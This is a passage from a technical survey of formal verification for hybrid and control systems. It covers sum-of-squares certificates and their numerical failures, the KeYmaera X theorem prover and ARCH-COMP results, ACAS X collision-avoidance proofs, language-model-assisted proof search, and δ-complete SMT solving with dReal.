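A condition that applies only on a region needs an extra term. For the starting interval, (x − 0.9)(1.1 − x) is nonnegative exactly when x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The first condition on B = x² − 1.3 then follows from the identity

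1.3 − x² = 5(x − 0.9)(1.1 − x) + (2x − 2.5)².

Inside the interval, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so B ≤ 0 there. Multiplying out the brackets is enough to check the equation. The solver finds the multiplier 5 and the square.

The SOS test can fail to certify a polynomial that is never negative. For example, the Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is nonnegative but is not a sum of squares. Magron (2019), in *Two-player games between polynomial optimizers and semidefinite solvers*, also uses it to show the opposite danger of false acceptance, since a numerical solver comes close to accepting it as a sum of squares.

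### A false sum of squares

The polynomial p = x² − 2x + 0.999999999 equals (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁹. At x = 1 its value is −10⁻⁹, so it is not a sum of squares. With z = (1, x), only one symmetric matrix Q satisfies p = zᵀQz. Its rows are (0.999999999, −1) and (−1, 1), and its determinant is −10⁻⁹, so it is not positive semidefinite. But a solver that tolerates coefficient errors of 10⁻⁷ can return a matrix with 1 in place of 0.999999999. That matrix is positive semidefinite and represents (x − 1)², so the solver reports success.

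An error of 10⁻⁹ looks harmless, and often it is. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs*, gives an example where the damage was large. A program repeatedly sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and then x₂ to −x₁, starting anywhere in a disc of radius 1.5. The widely used solver SDPT3 returned a polynomial p and with it the claim that p ≥ 0 is an invariant of the program. All of the solver's standard error measures were below 10⁻⁸. Apart from two terms with coefficients of −5·10⁻⁷, the polynomial is

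p = 1 + 2.46(x₁² + x₂² − x₁²x₂²).

We can refute the claim by hand. If x₁ and x₂ both start at 1.06, three passes through the loop take them to about (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4. After that the values grow without limit.

Roux's other example is a degree-6 polynomial that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 as an invariant of a small two-variable program. Roux found states that satisfy the claimed invariant but whose successors violate it. This refutes the invariant but does not show that the program misbehaves. Roux later proved a degree-8 invariant for the same program.

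These two cases show that false invariants occur but give little indication of how often. Roux also reports a systematic test on eight small controllers and filters, each in three variants. Of the 24 quadratic invariants the analyser computed, 22 passed a rigorous check. The other two failed because a heuristic chose an unsuitable shape for the invariant, not because of rounding.

The false invariants probably come less from rounding than from solvers stopping before they reach an exact solution. In linear programming, the best solution lies at a corner of a polyhedron, which the simplex method can reach exactly. The feasible region of an SDP is generally curved, so solvers use interior-point methods, which approach a solution and stop when the remaining error is small enough. Roux thinks this early stop matters much more than floating-point arithmetic. A solver that used exact fractions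 would be far slower and still return approximate answers. *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* (Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) also lists badly conditioned problems and problems whose feasible region has no interior as causes.

### Repair by rounding to fractions

One remedy is to turn the solver's matrix into an exact one. In 2007 John Harrison built a procedure for this into the proof assistant HOL Light, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to *Sum-of-square optimization for verification* (Roux, 2018), the procedure rounds the matrix entries to whole numbers, then to halves, thirds and so on. After each rounding, it checks in exact arithmetic whether the result is positive semidefinite.

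Suppose the solver returns t = 2.00000003 in the example above. The program rounds this to 2 and computes the three squares. Since the factors 2, 3 and 13/6 are positive, the proof is complete and nobody needs to trust the solver.

Entries that are rounded separately may no longer reproduce p. Helfried Peyrl and Parrilo therefore shift the rounded matrix until it satisfies the linear equations exactly, and only then test it. The shift is safe if the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is larger than the distance moved. (A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its smallest eigenvalue is at least zero.)

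In *SOS Certificate Repair via DSOS and Rational LP*, Wajid and Sankaranarayanan list four ways in which a seemingly successful SOS solution fails to become a proof. The most common is this loss of the identity after rounding. They compute the polynomial left over by the rounding and use a linear program to find a correction. The correction uses matrices in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such matrices are positive semidefinite, and linear inequalities can express the requirement, so an exact linear-programming solver can do the final step in fractions.

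Rounding can succeed even when the margin is very small. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) gives a counterexample to a conjecture in optimization. The numerical solution had a margin of only about 10⁻¹², yet it could be rounded to a rational certificate that passed an exact check. But the exact check requires a lot of computation for large matrices, because the numerators and denominators can grow enormously along the way.

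### Repair by proving that a solution lies nearby

The other remedy keeps the approximate matrix and proves that a correct one exists nearby. Suppose Q has s rows and the coefficients of zᵀQz differ from those of p by at most ε. We can spread these differences over a symmetric matrix E whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value, so that p = zᵀ(Q + E)z holds exactly. Adding E lowers the smallest eigenvalue of Q by at most sε. If that eigenvalue is at least sε, then Q + E is positive semidefinite and p is a sum of squares, so the program does not need to compute E.

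In the false example, s is 2 and ε is 10⁻⁹, so the smallest eigenvalue must be at least 2·10⁻⁹ for the matrix to pass the test. It is 0, so the matrix fails. If the constant term of p is 1.001 instead, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0005, and the matrix passes easily even with a coefficient error of 10⁻⁸.

To test the eigenvalue, the program subtracts sε from each diagonal entry and attempts a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as RᵀR. The decomposition fails if it requires the square root of a negative number or a division by zero. Rounding could let a matrix pass when it should fail, so the program first subtracts another small number c from the diagonal. A theorem by Siegfried Rump shows how large c must be. Martin-Dorel and Roux estimate that for typical matrices of up to 1,000 rows, c is at most 10⁻¹⁰, while sε is around 10⁻⁵, so guarding against the checker's own rounding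 adds almost nothing to the margin the test already requires.

The solver often returns a matrix at the edge of the permitted region, and the test then fails even when the statement is true. Roux and colleagues therefore add padding by requiring, from the outset, that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue exceed sε. The solver's stopping tolerance gives a usable estimate of ε in advance.

Martin-Dorel and Roux put this test into ValidSDP, a library for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023) report in *ValidSDP* that the proof of the Cholesky theorem takes six pages on paper and about 5,100 lines in Coq. Roux reported in December 2025 that the library was still compatible with the latest Rocq version.

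Roux's 2018 benchmarks compare both remedies inside Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver. On 168 numerical problems, many of them from control programs, Alt-Ergo proved 27 alone and 36 with rounding to fractions. It proved 163 with the nearby-solution test, taking about 90 seconds in total. Z3, the best of four other SMT solvers, proved 47. These problems suited the method. On a general collection of 6,549 problems in real arithmetic, Alt-Ergo with the nearby-solution test proved 4,015 and Z3 proved 5,355. Roux therefore suggests combining the method with symbolic solvers.

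### Problems without slack

Both remedies work best when the correct matrices fill a region thick enough that a small error stays inside it. In *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, Monniaux (2009) argued that the reduction to SDPs generally produces problems without such a region. The correct matrices then form a plane, a line or a single point, and a numerical answer almost always misses it, even when computed to a hundred digits.

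Monniaux's example starts from the requirements y² ≥ 2 and y⁴ ≤ 1, which contradict each other. The proof is the identity

(2/3 + y²/3)(y² − 2) + (1/3)(1 − y⁴) = −1.

If both requirements held, the left side could not be negative. Monniaux then replaced y by 3a + b + 1 and looked for a proof in terms of a and b. The resulting SDP has three unknowns, and every solution lies on the plane 9α₁ − α₂ = 10. The solvers SDPA and DSDP both failed. Numerical solving works again if the plane's equation is used to eliminate an unknown. But finding that equation may take as much exact algebra as solving the whole problem, and Monniaux concluded that the approach was impractical.

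Engineers design control systems to tolerate small errors, so the properties to be proved usually hold with some margin. The 163 proofs out of 168 support this. Roux notes that the rounding errors a controller makes when it runs are also usually small enough to fit within the slack of a numerically computed invariant. A separate calculation can bound these errors and confirm that the invariant still holds.

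A robust problem can still lead to an SDP without slack. Monniaux's two requirements contradict each other by a wide margin, since y² cannot be both at least 2 and at most 1. Translating the problem into an SDP removed the slack, because a and b can vary endlessly without changing 3a + b.

The barrier certificate for x' = −x has a similar problem. If λ is 0, the third condition requires 2x² ≥ 0, which holds with equality at x = 0. With z = (1, x), the matrix for 2x² has an eigenvalue of zero, so the nearby-solution test fails. Choosing λ = −1 turns the condition into x² + 1.3 ≥ 0, whose matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of 1. Changing the multiplier in the first condition from 5 to 10 also raises that condition's smallest eigenvalue from 0 to about 0.04. Neither change alters the system or the function B, so it can be worth trying another encoding before giving up on a certificate.

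Some problems remain degenerate however one writes them, and Monniaux and Pierre Corbineau later developed a better rounding method for these. *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2026) addresses the same problem in pure mathematics. The matrices it studies necessarily lie on the boundary, where standard rounding fails, and it constructs exact certificates by a different method.

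A rational solution may not exist. Suppose the matrix with rows (2, x) and (x, 1) and the matrix with rows (2x, 2) and (2, x) must both be positive semidefinite. The first requires x² ≤ 2, and the second requires x² ≥ 2 and x ≥ 0, so the only solution is √2. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, address such cases by constructing a system of polynomial equations from an approximate solution, without assuming that a rational solution exists.

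### Searching for the certificate and its proof together

The usual way to get a verified barrier certificate is to find a candidate with an SDP solver and then check it by quantifier elimination. If the elimination times out, the search was wasted. Panja and Platzer instead use the solver to find the function B and an algebraic witness of its validity together.

The witness relies on a theorem called the Real Nullstellensatz. A system of polynomial equations g₁ = 0, ..., gₖ = 0 has no real solution exactly when we can multiply each gᵢ by some polynomial and add the results to get a sum of the form 1 + φ₁² + ... + φₘ². Such a sum rules out a real solution because every gᵢ is zero at a solution, which would make the sum zero, but 1 plus a sum of squares is at least 1.

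The first condition of our example shows how this works. We want to prove that 1.3 − x² − 5(x − 0.9)(1.1 − x) is never negative. If it were negative at some x, then its negation would be positive there, and we could find a number s whose square, multiplied by that negation, gives 1. But the negation equals −(2x − 2.5)², so the equation becomes

1 + (s(2x − 2.5))² = 0,

which has no real solution. The left side is the witness.

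In general, the solver has to find both B and the squares. Panja and Platzer use a Gröbner basis, a standard form for systems of polynomial equations, to test by division whether a polynomial is a valid witness. The test yields further constraints on the SDP's unknowns, so they can include the test in the search for B.

Panja and Platzer write that this eliminates the need for verification after the search. It does avoid quantifier elimination, but the solver still computes in floating-point arithmetic, so they round the witness matrix to fractions and test again whether it is positive semidefinite. They build the witness from the condition on the starting states, and the sums of squares behind the other two conditions also need an exact check. They demonstrated the method on four examples, too few to show how often the rounding fails.

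All of these methods search numerically and check exactly, though an exact check may use floating-point numbers if a theorem bounds their errors. Soundness depends only on the check, so the search can use any method. *NeuralCert* (2026) separates search from checking in the same way for extremal problems in mathematics. It uses floating-point computation to find a promising structure, and only integers and fractions in the final certificate. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), a language model proposes a barrier certificate, which may violate the conditions, and an SOS step then looks for a valid one. If a numerical solver performs that step, its answer needs checking too.

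### The limits of dimension and degree

The matrix Q has one row for each monomial in z. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, there can be as many as (n + d choose d) rows. With 10 variables and degree 6 this is 286, which ordinary solvers can handle. With 100 variables and degree 4 it is 5,151, and the symmetric matrix has more than 13 million independent entries. SpaceEx could handle linear systems with 100 variables. SDP relaxations of neural networks later ran into the same growth in matrix size.

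The degree matters as much as the dimension. On one family of three-variable problems, ValidSDP took 14 seconds at degree 8, 67 at degree 12 and 354 at degree 16, and found no proof at degree 20 within the 15-minute limit. At degree 16, the numerical search without the Coq proof took 203 seconds, so a faster checker alone would not help much.

A user also cannot know in advance what degree a proof needs. Monniaux cites a theoretical bound, but it grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials and is too large to be useful. In practice, people choose a low degree and raise it if the search fails. Choosing the degree this way does not affect soundness, but a failed search never shows that the system is unsafe.

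Roux's work began with flight-control software, where a typical goal is to prove that an aircraft cannot enter a stall. Real flight-control programs switch and interpolate between many controllers for different speeds, altitudes and weights, and they add further discrete logic to protect the aircraft. Roux wrote in October 2025 that such proofs were still out of reach.

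## From 2008: theorem proving for hybrid systems

A barrier certificate is a proof in one fixed form. In 2008 André Platzer published differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for more varied proofs about hybrid systems, in which a person or a program combines many small steps. The prover KeYmaera implemented dL in the same year, and two successors followed. The current one, KeYmaera X, dates from 2015. Mitsch and Platzer note in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* that the three provers share a core logic but no code.

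### Programs that contain differential equations

dL describes a hybrid system as a program instead of an automaton. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, in *KeYmaera X*, list the statements of these hybrid programs, of which the most important are:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| ?F | Continue only if F is true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
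| `α*` | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| {x' = f(x) & Q} | Follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q holds |

The formula [α]P means that P is true in every state that the program α can reach. A safety claim has the form A → [α]P, which means that if A holds at the start, no run of α ends in a state that violates P. The formula ⟨α⟩P means that at least one run of α ends in a state where P is true.

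Fulton and colleagues prefer programs to automata because proving a property of each part of an automaton does not establish it for the whole. With programs, the proof can follow the structure of the program's text. For example, [α ∪ β]P is true exactly when [α]P and [β]P are both true, so a proof about a choice between α and β becomes two smaller proofs.

### A car that brakes in time

Suppose a car must not pass a stop line at position m. Its position is x and its speed is v. The brakes reduce the speed by b metres per second every second, and the controller decides at least once every ε seconds whether to coast or brake. In dL:

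- Controller (ctrl): `(?v² ≤ 2b(m − x − εv); a := 0) ∪ a := −b`
- Physics (plant): `t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}`
- Theorem: `v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] x ≤ m`

A car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and the theorem assumes that it has at least this much room at the start. The controller may coast only if the car will still have enough room to stop after ε seconds at its current speed. If b is 5, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. If ε is half a second, it may coast only while the line is at least 50 metres away.

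The program contains a loop, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition J that each pass through the loop preserves. The proof has six steps:

1. Choose J: v² ≤ 2b(m − x), together with v ≥ 0 and b > 0.
2. J holds at the start, because it is the assumption of the theorem.
3. J implies x ≤ m. Since v² is never negative and b is positive, m − x cannot be negative.
4. It remains to show that one pass preserves J. The controller has two options, so this step splits into two cases.
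5. If the car coasts, its speed stays the same and after t seconds it is at x + vt. Since t ≤ ε, the remaining room satisfies 2b(m − x − vt) ≥ 2b(m − x − εv). By the controller's test, this is at least v², so J still holds.
6. If the car brakes, use the differential invariant rule, as in the earlier proof for x' = −x. The left side of J, v², changes at the rate 2v·v' = −2bv. The right side, 2b(m − x), changes at the rate −2b·x' = −2bv. The two rates are equal, so v² cannot overtake 2b(m − x) and J still holds.

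The first step is the difficult one. The obvious candidate, x ≤ m, fails as a loop invariant because it also holds for a car that reaches the line at full speed.

### What the proof covers

The theorem holds for every braking strength b, every position of the line and every reaction time ε. It also covers any number of controller decisions and every starting position and speed, however large, that leave enough room. A flowpipe tool such as Flow* would need a number or a bounded interval for each of these quantities, as well as limits on time and on the number of jumps.

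*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference in time horizon. In a 2025 competition, tools had to analyse a predator-prey model for only 3.64 units of time. Kabra and colleagues proved a property of a related model for unlimited time, with its four parameters left symbolic.

A proof of this kind still depends on the model. If wet brakes deliver less than b, the theorem does not apply to the car. A correct theorem can also be almost trivial. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) illustrate their input format with a car that accelerates or brakes. The theorem states that the car's speed never becomes negative, which follows immediately because the model lets the differential equation run only while v ≥ 0. This is harmless in a syntax example, but a prover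 would accept an equally trivial theorem about a real aircraft.

### A small kernel and untrusted search

A proof of a realistic system can have thousands of steps, and an error in the prover could invalidate any of them. Fulton and colleagues therefore split KeYmaera X into two parts. Only the kernel can create the objects that represent proved statements, and the rest of the code, including the user interface and the proof search, can only read them. The kernel had about 1,700 lines of code in 2015, and the KeYmaera X website now gives its size as 2,000 lines.

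The search programs, called tactics, decide which rule to try next. One tactic might guess loop invariants and another might solve simple differential equations, but each must build its result from kernel steps. A faulty tactic can waste time or fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem. The original KeYmaera didn't separate the search from a trusted kernel in this way, which made it harder to extend safely. The sum-of-squares methods also separate an untrusted search from a trusted check.

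The kernel can be small because of a rule called uniform substitution, which replaces the symbols in an axiom with actual formulas and programs. One axiom is p → [a]p, which means that if p is true, it is still true after program a runs. This is valid only if a changes nothing that p depends on. If we substitute "x = 0" for p and "x := 1" for a, we get the false statement that if x is 0, it is still 0 after the program sets it to 1.

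Provers traditionally attach a side condition to each such axiom, and programmers have to implement every one correctly. Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, moved these checks into the substitution rule, which blocks the step above because x := 1 changes x. The axioms are then a short list of ordinary formulas (49 in the 2015 kernel) that a person can inspect.

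Platzer also proved that the calculus is sound and relatively complete. Relative completeness means that the axioms are enough to derive every true formula of dL from true basic facts about differential equations. This is compatible with safety being undecidable, because no algorithm can supply all those facts.

### The exception: real arithmetic

The third step of the car proof is to show that v² ≤ 2b(m − x) and b > 0 imply x ≤ m for all real numbers. This is a statement of real arithmetic, with no program or differential equation. Most proofs in KeYmaera X end in statements like this, which the prover sends to Z3, Mathematica or Wolfram Engine. It accepts the answer without checking a proof, so it could certify a false theorem if one of these tools wrongly reports that a statement is true.

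A comparison of arithmetic methods helps to explain this choice. In *Real World Verification*, Platzer, Quesel and Rümmer (2009) built several such methods into the original KeYmaera and ran them on the same 97 problems from train control, air traffic, program verification and geometry. Most methods had 600 seconds per problem. The table gives totals counted from the full results in their technical report. The last column covers 21 problems from the European Train Control System.

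| Method | Solved, of 97 | Train control, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier elimination (Mathematica) | 96 | 21 |
| Quantifier elimination (Redlog, with virtual substitution) | 95 | 19 |
| Gröbner bases combined with semidefinite programming | 75 | 16 |
| Semidefinite programming (HOL Light) | 68 | 6 |
| Gröbner bases alone (Mathematica) | 34 | 3 |

Gröbner bases did poorly alone because they don't use the special properties of real numbers. For example, they cannot refute x² = −1, because it has a solution in the complex numbers.

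The combined method was new. It searches for the kind of witness that Panja and Platzer later used for barrier certificates. For example, suppose that x ≥ y and z ≥ 0 did not imply xz ≥ yz. Then there would be real numbers a, b and c with x − y = a², z = b² and (yz − xz)c² = 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives 1 + (abc)² = 0, which is impossible. The program finds the squares numerically, then rounds and checks them much as Harrison's procedure does.

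The comparison slightly overstates the strength of the weaker methods, because when a problem mixed "for all" with "there exists", Mathematica removed the "there exists" part before any method was applied. Implementation also mattered a great deal. KeYmaera's own version of the semidefinite method solved only 31 problems, less than half as many as the version in HOL Light.

Platzer and colleagues noted that quantifier elimination, the fastest method, was also the hardest to check because it does not produce a simple certificate. The two semidefinite methods return an identity that anyone can check by multiplying it out. They suggested using a fast, untrusted program during the search and then rechecking the finished proof with a slower program that produces its own proof. But the proof-producing program they tested needed about 400 seconds to start and solved fewer problems than the leading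 programs.

Another remedy is to verify the elimination program itself. In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (2021), Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues call the external tools a "weak link" in otherwise trustworthy proofs. They used Isabelle/HOL, a general proof assistant, to write and verify a replacement based on virtual substitution.

This method removes a variable by substituting the solutions of an equation for it, then rewriting the result without roots. Suppose x² = 2 and xy² + 2y + 1 = 0. For x = √2, the second equation becomes √2·y² = −(2y + 1). The left side is never negative, so 2y + 1 ≤ 0, and squaring both sides gives 2y⁴ = (2y + 1)². These two root-free conditions on y replace the equation containing √2. The method works only when the variable being removed appears to at most the second power.

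The replacement solved 304 of 378 test problems. Wolfram Engine solved 322 when restricted to the same method, and almost all when allowed to use others. Scharager and colleagues also tested each program on many of the problems and their negations. Redlog gave contradictory answers on 96 of them, and SMT-RAT, another solver, on 41. In one of its modes, SMT-RAT had been ignoring "for all" and "there exists" without warning. Redlog's developers fixed its errors after hearing of them.

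Neither Z3 nor Wolfram Engine contradicted itself in the test, which is reassuring for users of KeYmaera X, but the test could not have revealed a program that was consistently wrong on a harder problem. The verified replacement took about 23,000 lines in Isabelle, many times the size of the KeYmaera X kernel. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) removed the restriction to low powers, but the competition reports of 2025 and 2026 still describe a verified back end for KeYmaera X as under development. KeYmaera X was built around a minimal trusted core, yet it has relied on unverified arithmetic for more than a decade because the verified alternatives solve fewer problems or take longer.

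### The theorem-proving results of 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Its theorem-proving category has three modes. In scripted mode, a person supplies a detailed proof plan. In hints mode, the model includes useful facts such as loop invariants. In automatic mode, the prover receives only the model and the property. The table shows how many examples KeYmaera X proved. The first number in each pair is from Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and the second is for 2026.

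| Category | Examples | Scripted | Hints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design shapes (small, varied models) | 61 | 60, 60 | 52, 49 | 50, 50 |
| Nonlinear continuous models | 141 | 107, 101 | 96, 56 | 59, 85 |
| Hybrid games | 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8, 8 | 6, 5 | 5, 5 |

The largest improvement was in automatic proofs about nonlinear models, from 59 to 85. Mitsch and colleagues attribute this to simpler automation tactics, a better generator of nonlinear invariants and the use of several arithmetic programs at once. Some of it may come from differences in the test conditions. The 2025 runs used only Wolfram Engine, while the 2026 runs also used Z3 and ran on a different computer.

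The large drop in hints mode, from 96 to 56, came from a change to KeYmaera X's command-line interface. Until 2025, the prover switched to full automation whenever a user-supplied tactic failed, and the change removed this fallback. The prover therefore did worse with hints than without them, although its underlying methods had not become weaker. Mitsch and colleagues do not explain the smaller drop in scripted mode, from 107 to 101.

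Results did not improve on the larger case studies, which model trains, aircraft and robots. Automatic mode again proved five of the eight, and the other three still needed a person's help. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) for the competition's nonlinear category also lists KeYmaera X as an entrant, alongside numerical tools such as CORA and JuliaReach.

The other entrants in the theorem-proving category were HHL Prover and its newer relative HHLPy. HHL Prover runs inside Isabelle/HOL and can handle parallel processes that exchange messages. It proved 49 of the 61 design-shape examples. In a separate case study, its developers proved that a scheduler never lets two tasks run at once, even when an urgent task interrupts another.

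HHLPy has a simpler interface but handles only sequential programs, and the user has to supply the invariants and proof rules. It proved 50 of the design-shape examples and 103 of the nonlinear models. Its developers also used it on a water tank controller from the documentation of Simulink, a modelling program. No single invariant worked for the whole differential equation, so they divided it into three modes by how fast the water level changes and wrote invariants for each. HHLPy then generated more than 690 smaller statements, and external solvers proved all of them automatically. Together, these statements show that the water level always stays between 190 and 1,100.

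### Proving when collision advice is safe

One industrial application concerns ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing it to replace TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry.

A simplified encounter shows what there is to prove. Suppose an intruder flies level at the same height as our aircraft and will come dangerously close in 10 seconds. The system advises a climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches that rate. If t seconds is long enough to reach climb rate v at acceleration a, our aircraft gains vt − v²/(2a) feet in that time. In 10 seconds it gains about 211 feet, so the advice is safe if the two aircraft need 100 feet of vertical separation. If the intruder is only 5 seconds away, our aircraft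 gains about 86 feet and the same advice is too late.

A simulation would check such encounters one at a time, but with dL a person can prove that a formula of this kind guarantees safety for every distance, speed and acceleration in the model. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) determined the geometric configurations in which the advice is safe under their model. Their 2015 paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared such a theorem with the actual system and described several cases in which the then-current version's advice conflicted with the theorem.

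With this approach, engineers do not have to verify the ACAS X software line by line. The proof concerns a separate, simpler model, and engineers can then compare the software's advice with the proved conditions. Advice that violates a condition would not necessarily lead to a collision, because a condition can be sufficient for safety without being necessary, but engineers can use these violations to identify which encounters to examine.

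The guarantee also depends on what the intruder may do. Earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X had severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, as Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They instead modelled the encounter as a hybrid game, in which each aircraft makes its own choices and the proof has to account for an uncooperative intruder.

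### The human effort, and how language models reduce it

In work such as the ACAS X proofs, experts have to build the model, find the conditions for safety and guide the prover through the argument. Kabra and colleagues describe an example that took a human expert three days to prove. It concerns the cooling of a nuclear power plant, where the controller must absorb enough heat without discharging too much coolant.

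Kabra and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for this and four other difficult examples. GPT-5 analyses the problem, then proposes a tactic, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again. This procedure proved all five examples within eight runs and a budget of 24 dollars per example, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. When GPT-5 received the full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

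Five examples are too few to estimate a general success rate, especially since Kabra and colleagues designed them to defeat existing automation. But KeYmaera X is well suited to this use because its kernel checks each step, so nobody needs to trust the language model. The arithmetic programs remain the weak point, and a search that calls them more often is more likely to encounter an error in one.

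In the predator-prey example, a forest department may release extra animals at unpredictable times and must keep both populations above a minimum. The equations have an equilibrium at which neither population changes. If both populations start at or below it, the department can raise them exactly to that point, where they stay for any length of time. GPT-5 found this argument and turned it into a 49-line tactic, using a less common rule for differential equations because the standard one did not apply directly.

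The theorem is correct for the model, but the strategy leaves no margin for error. Real populations would never match the equilibrium exactly. They would circle around it, so one would sometimes exceed its equilibrium level, and the department can add animals but not remove them.

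## From 2012: SMT solving with a numerical tolerance

KeYmaera X sends its arithmetic to programs such as Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula over numbers and other data and decides whether any values satisfy it. To prove a property, a user writes a formula that describes a counterexample. If no values satisfy the formula, the property holds.

Formulas about hybrid systems often contain sines, exponentials and solutions of differential equations. Once sine is allowed, no algorithm can decide every such formula exactly. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) therefore allows a small tolerance δ, which the user chooses. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is always correct, but an answer of "satisfiable" guarantees only that the formula has a solution when its constraints are loosened by δ. The solver dReal works this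 way, and dReach uses it to analyse hybrid systems.

### One exact answer and one tolerant answer

Every constraint can be written as t ≥ 0 or t > 0, where t is an expression in the variables. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces these constraints with t ≥ −δ and t > −δ. An equation f = 0 combines f ≥ 0 and −f ≥ 0, so its weakening is |f| ≤ δ. The weakening keeps every solution of the original formula and may add others.

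A procedure is δ-complete if it always halts with one of two correct answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

For example, x² = −0.0005 has no real solution. With δ = 0.001, its weakening is |x² + 0.0005| ≤ 0.001, which holds at x = 0. The definition therefore allows the solver to answer either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable", though the second would be a false alarm. With δ = 0.0001, the weakening has no solution, so "unsatisfiable" is the only correct answer.

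This overlap makes the problem easier. An exact procedure has to distinguish a function that touches zero from one that misses it by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but a δ-complete procedure can give the same answer for both.

### Why an algorithm exists

Gao and colleagues proved that a δ-complete procedure exists for every positive rational δ if each variable has a bounded range and each function is computable, meaning that a program can approximate its values to any requested precision. Computable functions include polynomials, exponentials, sines and solutions of differential equations whose right-hand sides are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rate of change varies at most in proportion to the change in state.

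The proof uses a grid. For a single equation f = 0, the procedure is:

1. Choose a grid so fine that f differs by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, answer "δ-satisfiable". The true value there is smaller than 5δ/8, so the point satisfies the weakening.
4. Otherwise, answer "unsatisfiable". The true size of f is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore more than δ/8 everywhere else, so f is never zero.

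For x² + 0.0005 = 0 with x between −1 and 1, a grid spacing of 0.000125 is fine enough and gives about 16,000 points. At x = 0 the function equals exactly δ/2, so the rounding error in step 2 determines which of the two correct answers the algorithm returns.

With ten variables, the same spacing would require about 10⁴² points, so the procedure is impractical, but it does show how hard the problem is in theory. If the functions are polynomials, exponentials and sines, the problem is NP-complete, like the satisfiability of ordinary Boolean formulas. With Lipschitz continuous differential equations, it is PSPACE-complete. Both results assume a fixed limit on the variables' ranges and on how deeply the functions are nested. A companion paper, *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), extends decidability to formulas that mix "for all" with "there exists", as long as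 every variable is bounded.

Fränzle's procedure can run forever because it keeps reducing the noise. A δ-complete procedure fixes the tolerance in advance, so it can return "δ-satisfiable" and stop.

### Pruning and splitting boxes

dReal divides the work between two programs. One handles the logic and selects a set of constraints that must hold together. The other uses interval constraint propagation to search for values that satisfy them.

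The search starts with a box containing all permitted values and tries to shrink it, a step called pruning. Suppose x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is above 2, then y² is above 4, which is too large for x, so the program can reduce the range of y to [0, 2].

When pruning makes no further progress, the program splits the box and searches each part separately. It discards a box if interval arithmetic shows that some constraint cannot hold there. If no boxes remain, it answers "unsatisfiable". If it cannot discard a box and the computed range of every constraint on that box is narrower than δ, it answers "δ-satisfiable". Each range contains zero, so every point in the box satisfies the weakening.

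The equation x² − 2x + 1.0002 = 0 shows how a false alarm arises. The left side equals (x − 1)² + 0.0002, so there is no real solution. Let x range from 0 to 2, with δ = 0.001. On the box [0, 0.5] the computed range is [0.0002, 1.2502], which excludes zero, so the program discards the box. Boxes closer to 1 are harder to discard, because interval arithmetic treats x² and 2x as independent. On the box [1, 1.00024] the computed range is about [−0.00029, 0.00069]. This range contains zero and is narrower than δ, so the program reports "δ-satisfiable".

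With δ = 0.0001, the program would keep splitting until it had discarded every box. The user could also write the equation as (x − 1)² + 0.0002 = 0. The computed range over the whole starting box is then [0.0002, 1.0002], and the program can answer "unsatisfiable" without splitting.

Gao and colleagues also identified three conditions that a pruning method must meet for the search to be δ-complete. It must never enlarge a box. It must never discard a real solution, or an "unsatisfiable" answer could be wrong. Finally, the computed range of the constraint must contain zero on every box the method keeps, or a "δ-satisfiable" answer could be wrong.

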